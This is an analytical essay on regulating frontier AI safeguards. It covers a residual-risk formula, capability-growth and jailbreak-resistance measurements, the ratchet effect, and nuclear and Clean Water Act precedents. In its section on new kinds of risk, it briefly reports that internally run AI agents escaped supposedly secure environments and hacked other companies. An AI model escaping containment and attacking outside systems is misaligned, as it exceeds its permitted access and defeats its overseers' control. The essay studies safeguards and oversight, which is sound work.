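Quick measurement is a developer's greatest advantage in routine safety work. A developer can rerun a filter test within hours, while the carmaker had to wait years to learn whether its new development process worked. Staff who see a quick result have a reason to continue. Developers can't measure progress against rare, severe harms as quickly, so the practices that guard against them are the most likely to lapse unnoticed.

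**Stable staff.** AI companies grow quickly and hire from one another, so the person who set up a safety practice may be gone within a year or two. In India, a change of manager did more damage than anything else. A developer can reduce its dependence on individuals by building the practice into its software. If the release system blocks a model's release until the filter has passed its test, a new manager has to remove the check deliberately, whereas a meeting can lapse because nobody schedules it. Software can't judge whether the test still makes sense, so the company also needs a proper handover to somebody who understands why the test exists.

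Of these conditions, **a stable process** is the one a fast-moving developer most clearly lacks. If the model, the users and the attackers all change between two measurements, the team can't easily tell whether its own change helped. Routine work such as handling alerts, controlling access to model weights and investigating incidents changes less from one release to the next, so improvements to it are more likely to last than improvements to a filter or a test set.

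## Whether improvement can keep pace with capabilities and attackers

A lasting safety improvement can still be too slow to keep pace with capabilities. If an AI developer halves its filter's failures, the harm from them may return to its earlier level within months, because the developer's newer models do more damage with each request that gets through. A factory that halves its defects and keeps them there doesn't face this problem, so its customers benefit permanently.

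### A formula for residual risk

Suppose the harm that a developer's models could do without safeguards doubles every d months, as the models become more capable and more people try to misuse them. Suppose also that the safeguards' failure rate, meaning the share of hostile requests that get through, halves every h months. After t months, potential harm has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d) and the failure rate has shrunk by a factor of 2^(t/h). If the residual risk started at R₀, it is now

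R₀ × 2^(t/d − t/h)

and it falls only if h is shorter than d. Nobody has measured d or h for the gravest AI risks, so the values here are illustrative. Let d be 6 months, which means that potential harm quadruples in a year, and let the developer start with a filter that stops 95 of every 100 hostile requests.

| Failure rate halves every | Failure rate after a year | Residual risk after a year |
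|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.0% | 1.6 × R₀ |
| 6 months | 1.25% | R₀ |
| 4 months | 0.6% | 0.5 × R₀ |

In the first row, the developer has cut its filter's failures by 60 percent in a year. An auditor would accept that as improvement, but people are less safe than before.

Fast improvement also becomes harder to verify as failures become rarer. With a failure rate of 5 percent, 100 test requests produce about five failures to study. If the rate falls to 0.6 percent after a year, the developer needs about 800 requests to find five, and after a second year at the same pace, about 6,400.

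### What happens between reviews

The formula assumes steady improvement, but many companies strengthen their safeguards only after a scheduled review. Suppose each review brings the risk back to its starting level and the safeguards stay the same until the next one. With yearly reviews, the risk climbs to 4 times its starting level before each review and averages 2.2 times that level over the year. With quarterly reviews, it climbs to 1.4 times and averages 1.2. The EU's code of practice sets a six-month interval for reports on a company's most capable models, which would let the risk double.

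Quarterly reviews also have an easier target. Each one has to cut the failure rate by about 30 percent, whereas a yearly review has to cut it by 75 percent at once. But a quarterly review that only reruns an old test leaves the safeguards unchanged.

### Half-lives from quality programmes

The best source of realistic values for h is the work of Arthur Schneiderman, who ran the quality programme at Analog Devices, the chipmaker that laid off workers after its factories improved. In 1984 he saw the results of a Japanese team working to eliminate soldering defects from circuit boards at Yokogawa Hewlett-Packard. The team started with a defect rate of 0.4 percent, or about two defects per board, and repeated the plan-do-check-act cycle, removing one cause of defects each time.

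In *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method*, Schneiderman recalls plotting defect figures on a logarithmic scale. The first three years fell on a straight line, which meant that defects had halved every 3.6 months. The half-life then lengthened to about 8 months. Most of the remaining defects came from the design of the boards, so the team had to bring in the designers. The team still cut defects by a factor of more than 10,000 over five years.

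In *Business Publications*, Schneiderman reports that he went on to analyse nearly 100 improvement efforts for a 1988 article and found that each improved at a constant rate. The half-life was usually between six and twelve months. It depended on technical and organisational complexity, each of which he rates as low, medium or high in *The Half-life/Complexity Matrix*. Technical complexity is high when the technology is new. Organisational complexity is high when a process depends on other departments or companies, and it slowed improvement two to three times as much as technical complexity did. The simplest processes had a half-life of one month and the most complex 22 months.

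A filter for a frontier model is complex both technically and organizationally. The technology is new, and Anthropic needed product engineers, customer staff and cloud companies to make its classifiers work. If risk would double every 6 months without improvement (d = 6 months), and improvement halves it every 12 months, risk still doubles in a year. With a half-life of 22 months, it rises to 2.7 times its starting level. Routine safety work is simpler and looks more like soldering. If a developer sometimes forgets to switch the filter on in a new product, one team can probably find and remove the causes within a few months.

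These half-lives are probably optimistic. Schneiderman looked for exemplary cases, and he meant the half-life as the fastest rate that small improvements can achieve. He warns that many organisations fall well short of it. In strategy+business' *Are There Limits to Total Quality Management?*, he recounts that progress at his own company, Analog Devices, began to level off after nearly four years, and that the top executives blamed their own lack of visible commitment. However, a developer can retrain and test a filter within days, which no circuit board factory could match.

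### The five duties in the formula

The table compares what each duty requires of the filter over a year in which potential harm quadruples. The risk starts at 1.

| Duty | Required change in the failure rate | Risk after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-measure | None | 4 |
| Maintain-effectiveness, where the objective is a blocking rate | None, as long as it stays at 5% | 4 |
| Maintain-effectiveness, where the objective is a level of risk | A fall to 1.25% at the yearly review | 1, after rising to almost 4 |
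| Continual-improvement | Any fall | 3.2 if the rate falls to 4% |
| State-of-the-art | The same fall as at the leading company | 0.5 if the leader's h is 4 months, 1.6 if it is 9 |
| Capability-triggered | A fall to 1.25% once potential harm has quadrupled | 1, after rising to almost 4 |

A continual-improvement duty requires only that h, the time it takes the failure rate to halve, be finite. A developer that goes from blocking 95 of every 100 requests to blocking 96 in a year complies, even though its failure rate would take about 37 months to halve at that pace.

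Under a state-of-the-art duty, a company's failure rate falls as fast as the leader's, but with a delay. If the leader's failure rate halves every four months and a rival copies each advance six months late, the rival's rate stays at 2.8 times the leader's, which is a serious but constant gap. If the leader improves too slowly, risk rises at every company that complies.

The yearly review and the capability threshold produce the same numbers here only because potential harm quadruples in exactly a year. If d shrinks to 3 months, the risk reaches 16 times its starting level before a yearly review. The threshold still limits it to 4 times that level, provided that the tests detect the crossing and the stronger filter is ready.

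Safeguards may not be ready in time for the next model. If the failure rate halves every 9 months, the developer needs 18 months to cut it to a quarter, while potential harm takes only 12 months to quadruple. A strict capability-triggered duty would make the next model wait six months, so slow progress on safeguards would delay the developer instead of exposing the public to more risk. Anthropic gave up this wait in version 3 of its policy. Without it, the threshold can only make people work harder to shorten the time it takes to halve the failure rate.

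### How fast capabilities are growing

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every 6.5 months since 2019, but every 4.3 months since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's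 Worth of Human Work*. The Japanese soldering team's defects also halved every 3.6 months. If potential harm grew in step with the time horizon, a developer would have to improve its safeguards as fast as that team did just to hold the risk constant.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has similar figures for hacking. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Later models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded even the faster trend.

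A revision of that size can reverse a regulator's conclusion. Suppose she had used this horizon as her measure of potential harm and knew that safeguards improved with an h of 6 months. In November 2025 she would have expected the risk to fall by about 30 percent over the next year, but in February she would have expected it to rise by almost half.

The growth rate of AI ability is better known than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but an error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) found in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that the choice of tasks alone often leaves the horizons uncertain by a factor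 of 2 in either direction.

A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's reports on tasks inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. METR's own update found that models were weak on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

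So d may well be longer than the benchmarks suggest for harms that require judgement, such as planning a long fraud against a particular company. Hacking is less reassuring because an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works or doesn't, so developers can train models on it as they do on the benchmarks.

### How long safeguards hold out

AISI also measures how much work its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, of two models released six months apart, the second took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, rose from minutes to several hours.

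The effort needed to break the models rose fortyfold in six months, but that doesn't mean the failure rate fell fortyfold. If it had, h would be little more than one month, and safeguards would be far ahead of capabilities. An attacker who gives up after an hour could break the first model but not the second, so the improvement stops her completely. A team with a week to spare can break both, and once it shares the method, other people can use it in minutes. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

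There is also little sign that such a leap happens every six months. In May 2026, AISI's attack team said it had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This test involved a different model and a different kind of request, so it doesn't form a trend with the earlier figures, but a second fortyfold gain would have raised the time to well over a hundred hours.

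Resistance to attack varies even more between companies than between model generations. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for less than $300. Attackers can choose the least secure of the four, so improving the most secure one does little to protect the public.

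FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard that contains only defences other developers already use. A state-of-the-art duty would work similarly. It is the quickest way to improve the weakest safeguards, because a company that copies a working defence can skip most of the research.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A new model can be better at hacking than its predecessor even after its developer tries to limit that skill. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model released in October 2026 whose weights anyone can download. In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

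Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that rise by less than 10 points. Moonshot could truthfully report a new safeguard that worked, and would comply with a duty to improve its safeguards, while releasing a model that solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as the previous one.

Moonshot also can't strengthen the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded. For those copies h is infinite, although attackers can keep building better tools around them. A developer that keeps its weights private can update its filter every week, but it can't stop attackers from turning to open models. AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. If d is 6 months, an open model 6 months behind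 would have roughly half the potential harm of the latest closed one, and even a perfect filter on the closed model wouldn't reduce that harm.

### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is 2.4 times as high as Kimi K3's, but it could be much more than 2.4 times as dangerous. Suppose an attack needs five different exploits in a row, and treat each model's score as its chance of succeeding at any one of them, independent of the others. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then be about 80 times as likely to complete the attack, because 2.4 multiplied by itself five times is about 80.

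| Version | One exploit | Five in a row, one try at each | Five in a row, three tries at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.4% | 17% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 61% | Over 99% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 35% | 97% |

Moonshot's cuts almost halve the chance of a successful attack if defenders notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, but they make hardly any difference if the attacker can quietly try again. The test score is the same in both cases, but the risk depends on how alert the defenders are.

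The arithmetic is rough because it assumes that each try has an independent chance of success. METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near the limit of its ability and failed every time on another third. Retrying wouldn't help with tasks that a model always fails.

A developer that looks only at an average score can also miss the result that matters most. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. The most serious outcome on the test is running arbitrary code on the target, which gives an attacker control. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models in the comparison did so on an average of 20.

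Equal multiples of a time horizon don't mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's horizons for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If potential harm follows difficulty more closely than it follows human working time, a constant doubling time for horizons doesn't give a constant d.

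Tests also stop distinguishing slightly better models from far better ones once the models pass every task. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI's longest hacking task, which takes an expert 12 hours, is too short to show where the best models would start to fail. The institute also limits how much text a model may process, to keep its results comparable. Without that limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

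Finally, the harm a model adds depends on what attackers already have. On Moonshot's test, the open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, slightly more than Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro. An attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model therefore gained little from K3.1 Pro, no matter how much it improved on its predecessor. By this measure, Moonshot met its stated aim of not pushing the limits of freely available models. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can seem harmless compared with the last while the total hazard keeps growing.

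### Sudden jumps

The formula treats ability as a smooth curve, but the public receives new ability in separate releases. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that METR's longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon might have barely changed or grown about thirteenfold.

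If a developer releases a much more capable model a week after a yearly review, the next review won't catch the jump for almost a year. A duty triggered by capabilities handles this better because the developer tests each model before releasing it, but the range of capability estimates can easily be wide enough to span a threshold. The developer can guard against this by acting on the upper end of the range, as Anthropic in effect did when it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed its biological threshold.

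### New kinds of risk

The formula also assumes that the safeguards address every risk. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running internally got onto the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies. Filtering customers' requests does not protect against this, because no customer made a request.

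Suppose a developer faces a known risk of size 1 and a new risk of size 0.2. Without safeguards, each would double every 6 months (d). On their own, the developer's safeguards would halve the known risk every 4 months (h), but nobody has built a safeguard against the new one. After a year, the known risk falls to 0.5 but the new one grows to 0.8, so the total rises from 1.2 to 1.3. After two years the total is almost 3.5, and the new risk accounts for more than nine-tenths of it.

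Most of the duties handle new kinds of risk badly. Fixed measures were chosen for older risks. A developer can satisfy a continual-improvement duty by improving its existing filter. A capability threshold helps only if whoever set it anticipated the danger, and a state-of-the-art duty can't require a safeguard until someone has invented one. A duty to keep total risk below a stated level covers new risks, but the developer must look for hazards that aren't yet on its list. Lawmakers can require that search separately, as Article 9 of the EU's AI Act does.

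### Attackers who adapt

Once the soldering team removed a cause of defects, it stayed removed, but attackers keep looking for new ways in. Suppose a developer halves its filter's failure rate every 4 months on a fixed set of test attacks, while attackers' new methods would double the failure rate every 12 months if the filter stayed the same. The true half-life of the failure rate is then 6 months, since 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. If d is also 6 months, the risk stays constant, but a developer relying on the fixed test set would calculate that the risk was halving every year.

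A continual-improvement duty would not expose the error, because the improvement on the test set is real. A duty to maintain effectiveness would not expose it either if its objective refers to that test set, nor would a duty triggered by capability growth, since the model's abilities haven't changed. The EU code comes closest to catching the error because it requires companies to test their safeguards with state-of-the-art methods, which should rule out a year-old collection of attacks.

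A regulator could make any of the five duties more reliable by specifying who does the testing and which methods they use. If an outside team attacks the filter before each review, including with methods that have appeared since the last one, the measured failure rate will reflect much of what attackers have learned. AISI's six hours testing ChatGPT is a measurement of this kind. To estimate h from it, the institute would have to repeat the test on each new model with the same kinds of request and a similarly skilled team, and publish the times.

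## Incentives, costs and rules on lowering requirements

Better tests of safeguards can give developers a reason to do less. If an outside team shows that a developer's filter blocks 99 of every 100 hostile requests, a regulator may start requiring 99. A developer that expects this may prefer to show the regulator only 95. Economists call holding back performance to avoid a higher future requirement the ratchet effect.

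### Why a company might hide what it can do

The ratchet effect is best known from planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this way of setting targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning, and models how a firm weighs this year's reward against next year's harder target. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) points out that planners use past results because the firm usually knows more than they do about what it can produce.

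Suppose the law requires a developer to block 95 of every 100 hostile requests. The developer could block 99 for an extra €4 million a year, and a large customer would pay the developer €5 million a year for exceeding the legal minimum. If 99 becomes the minimum, the customer stops paying extra. The table shows what the developer gains or loses over two years, in millions of euros.

| Regulator's policy and developer's choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
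|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement stays at 95, developer blocks 99 in both years | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Requirement follows performance, developer blocks 99 in year 1 | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| Requirement follows performance, developer blocks 95 in year 1 and 99 in year 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

If the requirement follows performance, the developer does better by hiding its ability in the first year, which lets through five times as many hostile requests as necessary. It blocks 99 in the second year only because the example ends there. A real duty has no final year, so the developer might keep hiding its ability.

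The regulator could promise to leave the requirement at 95, which would be better for both the developer and the public, but the developer has to believe her. If it thinks she will break the promise with probability p, blocking 99 in the first year is worth 2 − 5p and hiding its ability is worth 1, so it will block 99 only if p is below one in five. Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain that such promises are hard to make because nobody can foresee every contingency. Contracts therefore leave one side some discretion, and that side can use whatever the other has revealed. A regulator who has seen a developer block 99 requests would also find it hard to tell the public that 95 is enough.

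A larger reward doesn't solve the problem if the developer can collect it in the second year instead. The reward would have to be much larger in the first year, but then a less capable firm might collect it and leave before the harder target takes effect. In Laffont and Tirole's two-period model, no first-year scheme gets every firm to reveal its true ability, and many firms of different ability perform alike. The risk of firms leaving early matters less for AI developers than for contractors, because a developer can't escape a legal duty without leaving the market.

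The size of the ratchet effect in practice is uncertain. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, show that the usual statistical tests for it can produce false positives.

### Requirements set by rivals' performance

A company has less reason to hide its ability if its requirement depends on what others achieve. Suppose two identical developers, Alder and Birch, face the costs and rewards in the example, but each must match what the other achieved last year. The table shows Alder's total over two years.

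| | Birch blocks 99 in year 1 | Birch blocks 95 in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder blocks 99 in year 1 | −3 | +2 |
| Alder blocks 95 in year 1 | −4 | +1 |

Alder and Birch each do better by blocking 99, whatever the other does, and the public gets the better filter in both years. But each company would be €4 million better off if both held back, so they have a reason to collude. In 2021, the European Commission fined the German carmakers Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, and each can easily see what the others publish.

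Theory supports comparing firms when the same technical facts determine what each can achieve. The theoretical paper *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* finds that regulation then develops very differently than it would without such comparisons. However, a regulator who sets terms one period at a time still falls short if the amount she can make a firm pay is limited.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested another form of competition in laboratory experiments on labour markets. They observed a substantial ratchet effect without competition and almost none with it. But workers can look for a better employer, while developers can't switch regulators without giving up their market.

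Since 1999, Japan's Top Runner programme has based energy standards on the most efficient product on the market, with an allowance for expected technical progress. Manufacturers have several years to reach each standard, and must meet it on average across the products they sell in a category. The company with the most efficient refrigerator has little reason to hide it, because that company is already close to the next standard and its rivals must pay to catch up.

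Refrigerators became 55 percent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, although the government had expected about 30 percent. The programme may have worked better than planned, or the target may have been too easy. Manufacturers took part in the discussions that set the targets, so they could still gain by understating what was feasible.

### Requirements fixed for several years

Price-cap regulation deals with the ratchet effect by delaying the next increase in requirements. When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, the regulator let the company raise certain prices by three percentage points less than inflation each year for five years. If the company cut its costs faster, it kept the difference until the next review.

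This weakens the ratchet effect but doesn't remove it. A company that finds a way to save €1 million a year at the start of a five-year cap keeps €5 million. If it finds the saving in the last year, it keeps only €1 million, so it has a reason to wait until after the review.

The method also requires the regulator to leave a generous cap alone. In March 1995, weeks before new caps for British electricity distributors took effect, the regulator Stephen Littlechild announced that he might tighten them. He did so even though he had designed the original price cap for British Telecom and understood the value of commitment. Northern Electric, one of the distributors, had resisted a takeover by promising its shareholders large payments, which suggested that it could afford lower prices.

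For AI, a fixed blocking rate would be out of date long before the five years ended. If potential harm doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over that period. A regulator could instead fix the acceptable level of risk. The developer would then need a stronger filter because its models had become more dangerous, not because last year's filter had worked well. This would remove its reason to hide good safeguards but give it a reason to understate what its models can do.

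### Which AI duties invite this behaviour

A continual-improvement duty gives developers the most reason to hold back improvements if auditors treat last year's result as the new minimum. A team that finds three ways to strengthen its filter in January would then have reason to introduce only one a year. ISO/IEC 42001 mostly avoids this problem because it lets developers choose and adjust their own targets, but that also means it rarely forces them to do much.

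Under a state-of-the-art duty, a developer's own success matters less, but publishing it can raise the requirement for the whole industry. A leading developer that wants to burden its rivals will publish, while companies that expect to take turns in the lead may prefer not to.

Anthropic's promise to "maintain or improve" its existing safeguards mostly avoids the ratchet effect, because the minimum is the company's first generation of classifiers rather than its latest. Anthropic can generally try a stronger classifier and later withdraw it without breaking the promise.

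Capability-triggered duties create the opposite temptation, to avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed, because a developer that does so has to do more. Fixed-measure duties create neither temptation, because the results don't affect the requirement. A duty to maintain effectiveness also creates little of either, unless a regulator rewrites a company's objectives each time the company beats them.

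### Did rising requirements make nuclear power too expensive?

Critics of rising safety duties often cite nuclear power. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that "regulatory ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant, not counting inflation. Regulators added requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans for longer.

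Other researchers attribute less of the cost increase to regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of reactor containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. But some of the extra supervision probably served to satisfy regulators, so nobody can cleanly separate the two causes.

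Regulators also adopted many of the requirements in response to real failures. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled several safety systems. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Severe accidents are so rare that it is hard to prove either that the new rules prevented more of them or, as critics argue, that the rules achieved little.

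Radiation rules are a clearer case because one of them has no fixed end point. American nuclear plants and hospitals must keep people's exposure below set limits and also "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. Under that assumption, every further reduction has some value, and the only limit on how far a plant or hospital must go is what is reasonably achievable.

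In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed abolishing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) because licensees and regulators had often applied it "without a reasonable stopping point". According to the NRC, the reasonableness test had gradually become an expectation that plants use any available method of reducing doses. Plants vary widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and most spend considerably more than the NRC's guideline suggests.

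NRC took a different position in 2021, when it rejected petitions to drop the principle. It said then that a plant complies if it takes reasonable measures, even if its doses are not the lowest possible. NRC still considers that description correct, but now thinks practice has departed from it.

In its draft analysis, NRC estimates modest savings of about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry. Even if reactors received all of it, each of the roughly 94 in the United States would save only about $100,000 a year. NRC argues that ALARA has also held back innovation, but this effect would fall mainly on plants that haven't been built yet and is much harder to measure.

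### A cost test for new requirements

American regulators tried to control the ratcheting up of nuclear safety requirements long before they questioned ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. A backfit is, roughly, a new or changed requirement that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes on a plant it has already approved. In the 1980s, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NRC and the power companies disagreed about what counted as a backfit. It recommended that NRC impose one only if a designated official approved it based on a documented analysis.

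Under the NRC's backfit rule (section 50.109 of its regulations, as published in the eCFR), a new requirement must normally bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. A measure with a tiny benefit therefore fails even if it is cheap.

A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of NRC's backfit rule in 1987 because it improperly allowed NRC to consider economic costs, according to ELR's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). NRC rewrote the rule so that costs don't count when a change is necessary for adequate protection, and the court upheld the new version in 1989. NRC's guidelines also exclude costs when a backfit brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements.

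NRC justified new requirements in several ways after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Its list of past orders shows that it first required hardened vents, which release pressure from a reactor's containment, as necessary for adequate protection. It later required vents that would also work during a severe accident, and justified these as a substantial improvement worth the cost. For instruments that measure the water level in spent fuel pools, it granted an administrative exemption from the rule. The test didn't prevent NRC from acting after a disaster, but the exemption suggests that NRC found the test awkward to apply to a rare danger.

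A similar test for AI would protect developers from costly demands with little benefit. But if the analysis took a year, the developer might replace the model before the regulator finished. The regulator would also need a definition of adequate protection before disregarding costs, and the AI rules rarely contain one. Another weakness of the backfit rule is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants more safety. The NRC doesn't have to show that removing a requirement brings a substantial benefit.

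### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* says the order allowed 18 months to finish, set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050, and told NRC to reconsider ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable".

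NRC's radiation proposal would replace the principle, an open-ended duty to reduce risk, with a series of dose thresholds below the legal limits. A plant would have to take more protective measures as doses rose past each threshold. In effect, this would be a triggered duty like those in AI companies' frameworks. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) quotes NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying, "We're just removing the ambiguity."

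The proposal would also let workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses stayed within a limit over several years, and let companies apply for higher limits for members of the public. Doses could also rise towards the limits once plants no longer have to minimise them. NRC expects industry practice to help prevent this, and existing plants may keep their current programmes. Plants would still have reason to keep reducing doses, because NRC itself cites research suggesting that a harmless dose, if one exists, would be no higher than 1 rem, while workers may receive 5 rem a year. The Energy Department has already gone further and dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

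Other changes concern reactors. A July 2026 proposal combines 17 measures on topics from emergency preparedness to where companies may build, according to Power Magazine. In October, NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support licence applications with test data from government reactor projects (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). This rule could speed up licensing without lowering safety, because NRC still evaluates each commercial design itself.

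NRC has also moved to end a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large aircraft crash. American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* explains that NRC had never quantified the rule's benefits, and on reconsideration found that the added safety for future reactors would not justify the cost. This is a worrying precedent for AI safeguards against rare attacks, because their benefits are equally hard to quantify. In the radiation proposal, by contrast, NRC gives weight to savings that it couldn't quantify.

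The number of changes is itself a problem. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counts 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations and questions whether the NRC has adequately evaluated their cumulative effect on safety. It asks the NRC to justify each change that removes or materially alters a requirement. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which also wants faster licensing, recommends narrowly targeted adjustments instead of sweeping change. Both concerns apply to AI, since a developer could show that each of ten small relaxations is harmless and still have much weaker protection after the tenth.

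### The Clean Water Act's ban on weaker permits

American water law puts the burden of proof on those who want weaker limits. Factories and sewage plants need a permit to discharge pollutants into rivers, and must renew it at least every five years. In 1987, Congress added a rule against "backsliding" to the Clean Water Act, which generally prevents a new permit from having weaker limits than the old one.

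A regulator may relax a limit despite the ban if the plant has changed substantially, if new information would have justified a weaker limit from the start, or if events beyond the operator's control leave it no reasonable remedy. Revised regulations don't count as new information. Another exception applies if the operator installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still couldn't meet the limit. Even under an exception, the new limit must meet the current national minimum for that kind of discharge and must not cause a breach of the river's water quality standards.

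This is a ratchet with a few narrow exceptions, and it applies to the permit limit, not the plant's actual performance. A plant that discharges half of what its permit allows can later return to the full amount. That reduces the ratchet effect, provided the regulator doesn't base the next permit on the plant's good results.

The exception for equipment that doesn't work well enough would suit AI. If a developer builds the filter that the regulator demanded and it blocks 90 requests instead of the expected 95, the developer has done its part, but the risk remains. A regulator following the water law's logic would relax the demand on the filter only if the total risk stayed below a fixed limit, and keeping it there might mean restricting the model.

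### When an AI safeguard should lapse

A developer should be able to drop a safeguard that adds no protection. To show that it adds none, the developer would have to test the whole system with and without it, using current attacks. Suppose two filters each stop 90 of 100 hostile requests, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they stop 99, so removing one would let through 10 requests instead of 1. If both filters miss the same requests, removing one changes almost nothing. Testing each filter alone would give the same results in both cases.

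A safeguard that has never caught anyone may still be useful. If a serious attack comes once every five years on average, the chance of a year without one is about 82 percent. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard is unnecessary, and a developer should test it with realistic staged attacks instead of waiting for real ones.

A developer should also be free to replace a safeguard with a cheaper one that works as well, as the EU's code already allows. Showing that the replacement works as well is difficult. Suppose the safeguard is a filter that lets through 5 percent of hostile requests. The developer would need roughly 6,000 test requests for each filter to be reasonably sure that the new one isn't worse by more than one percentage point. A test with only 100 requests could easily miss a difference of several points. The developer can run the new filter alongside the old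 one for a few months and examine every case where they disagree.

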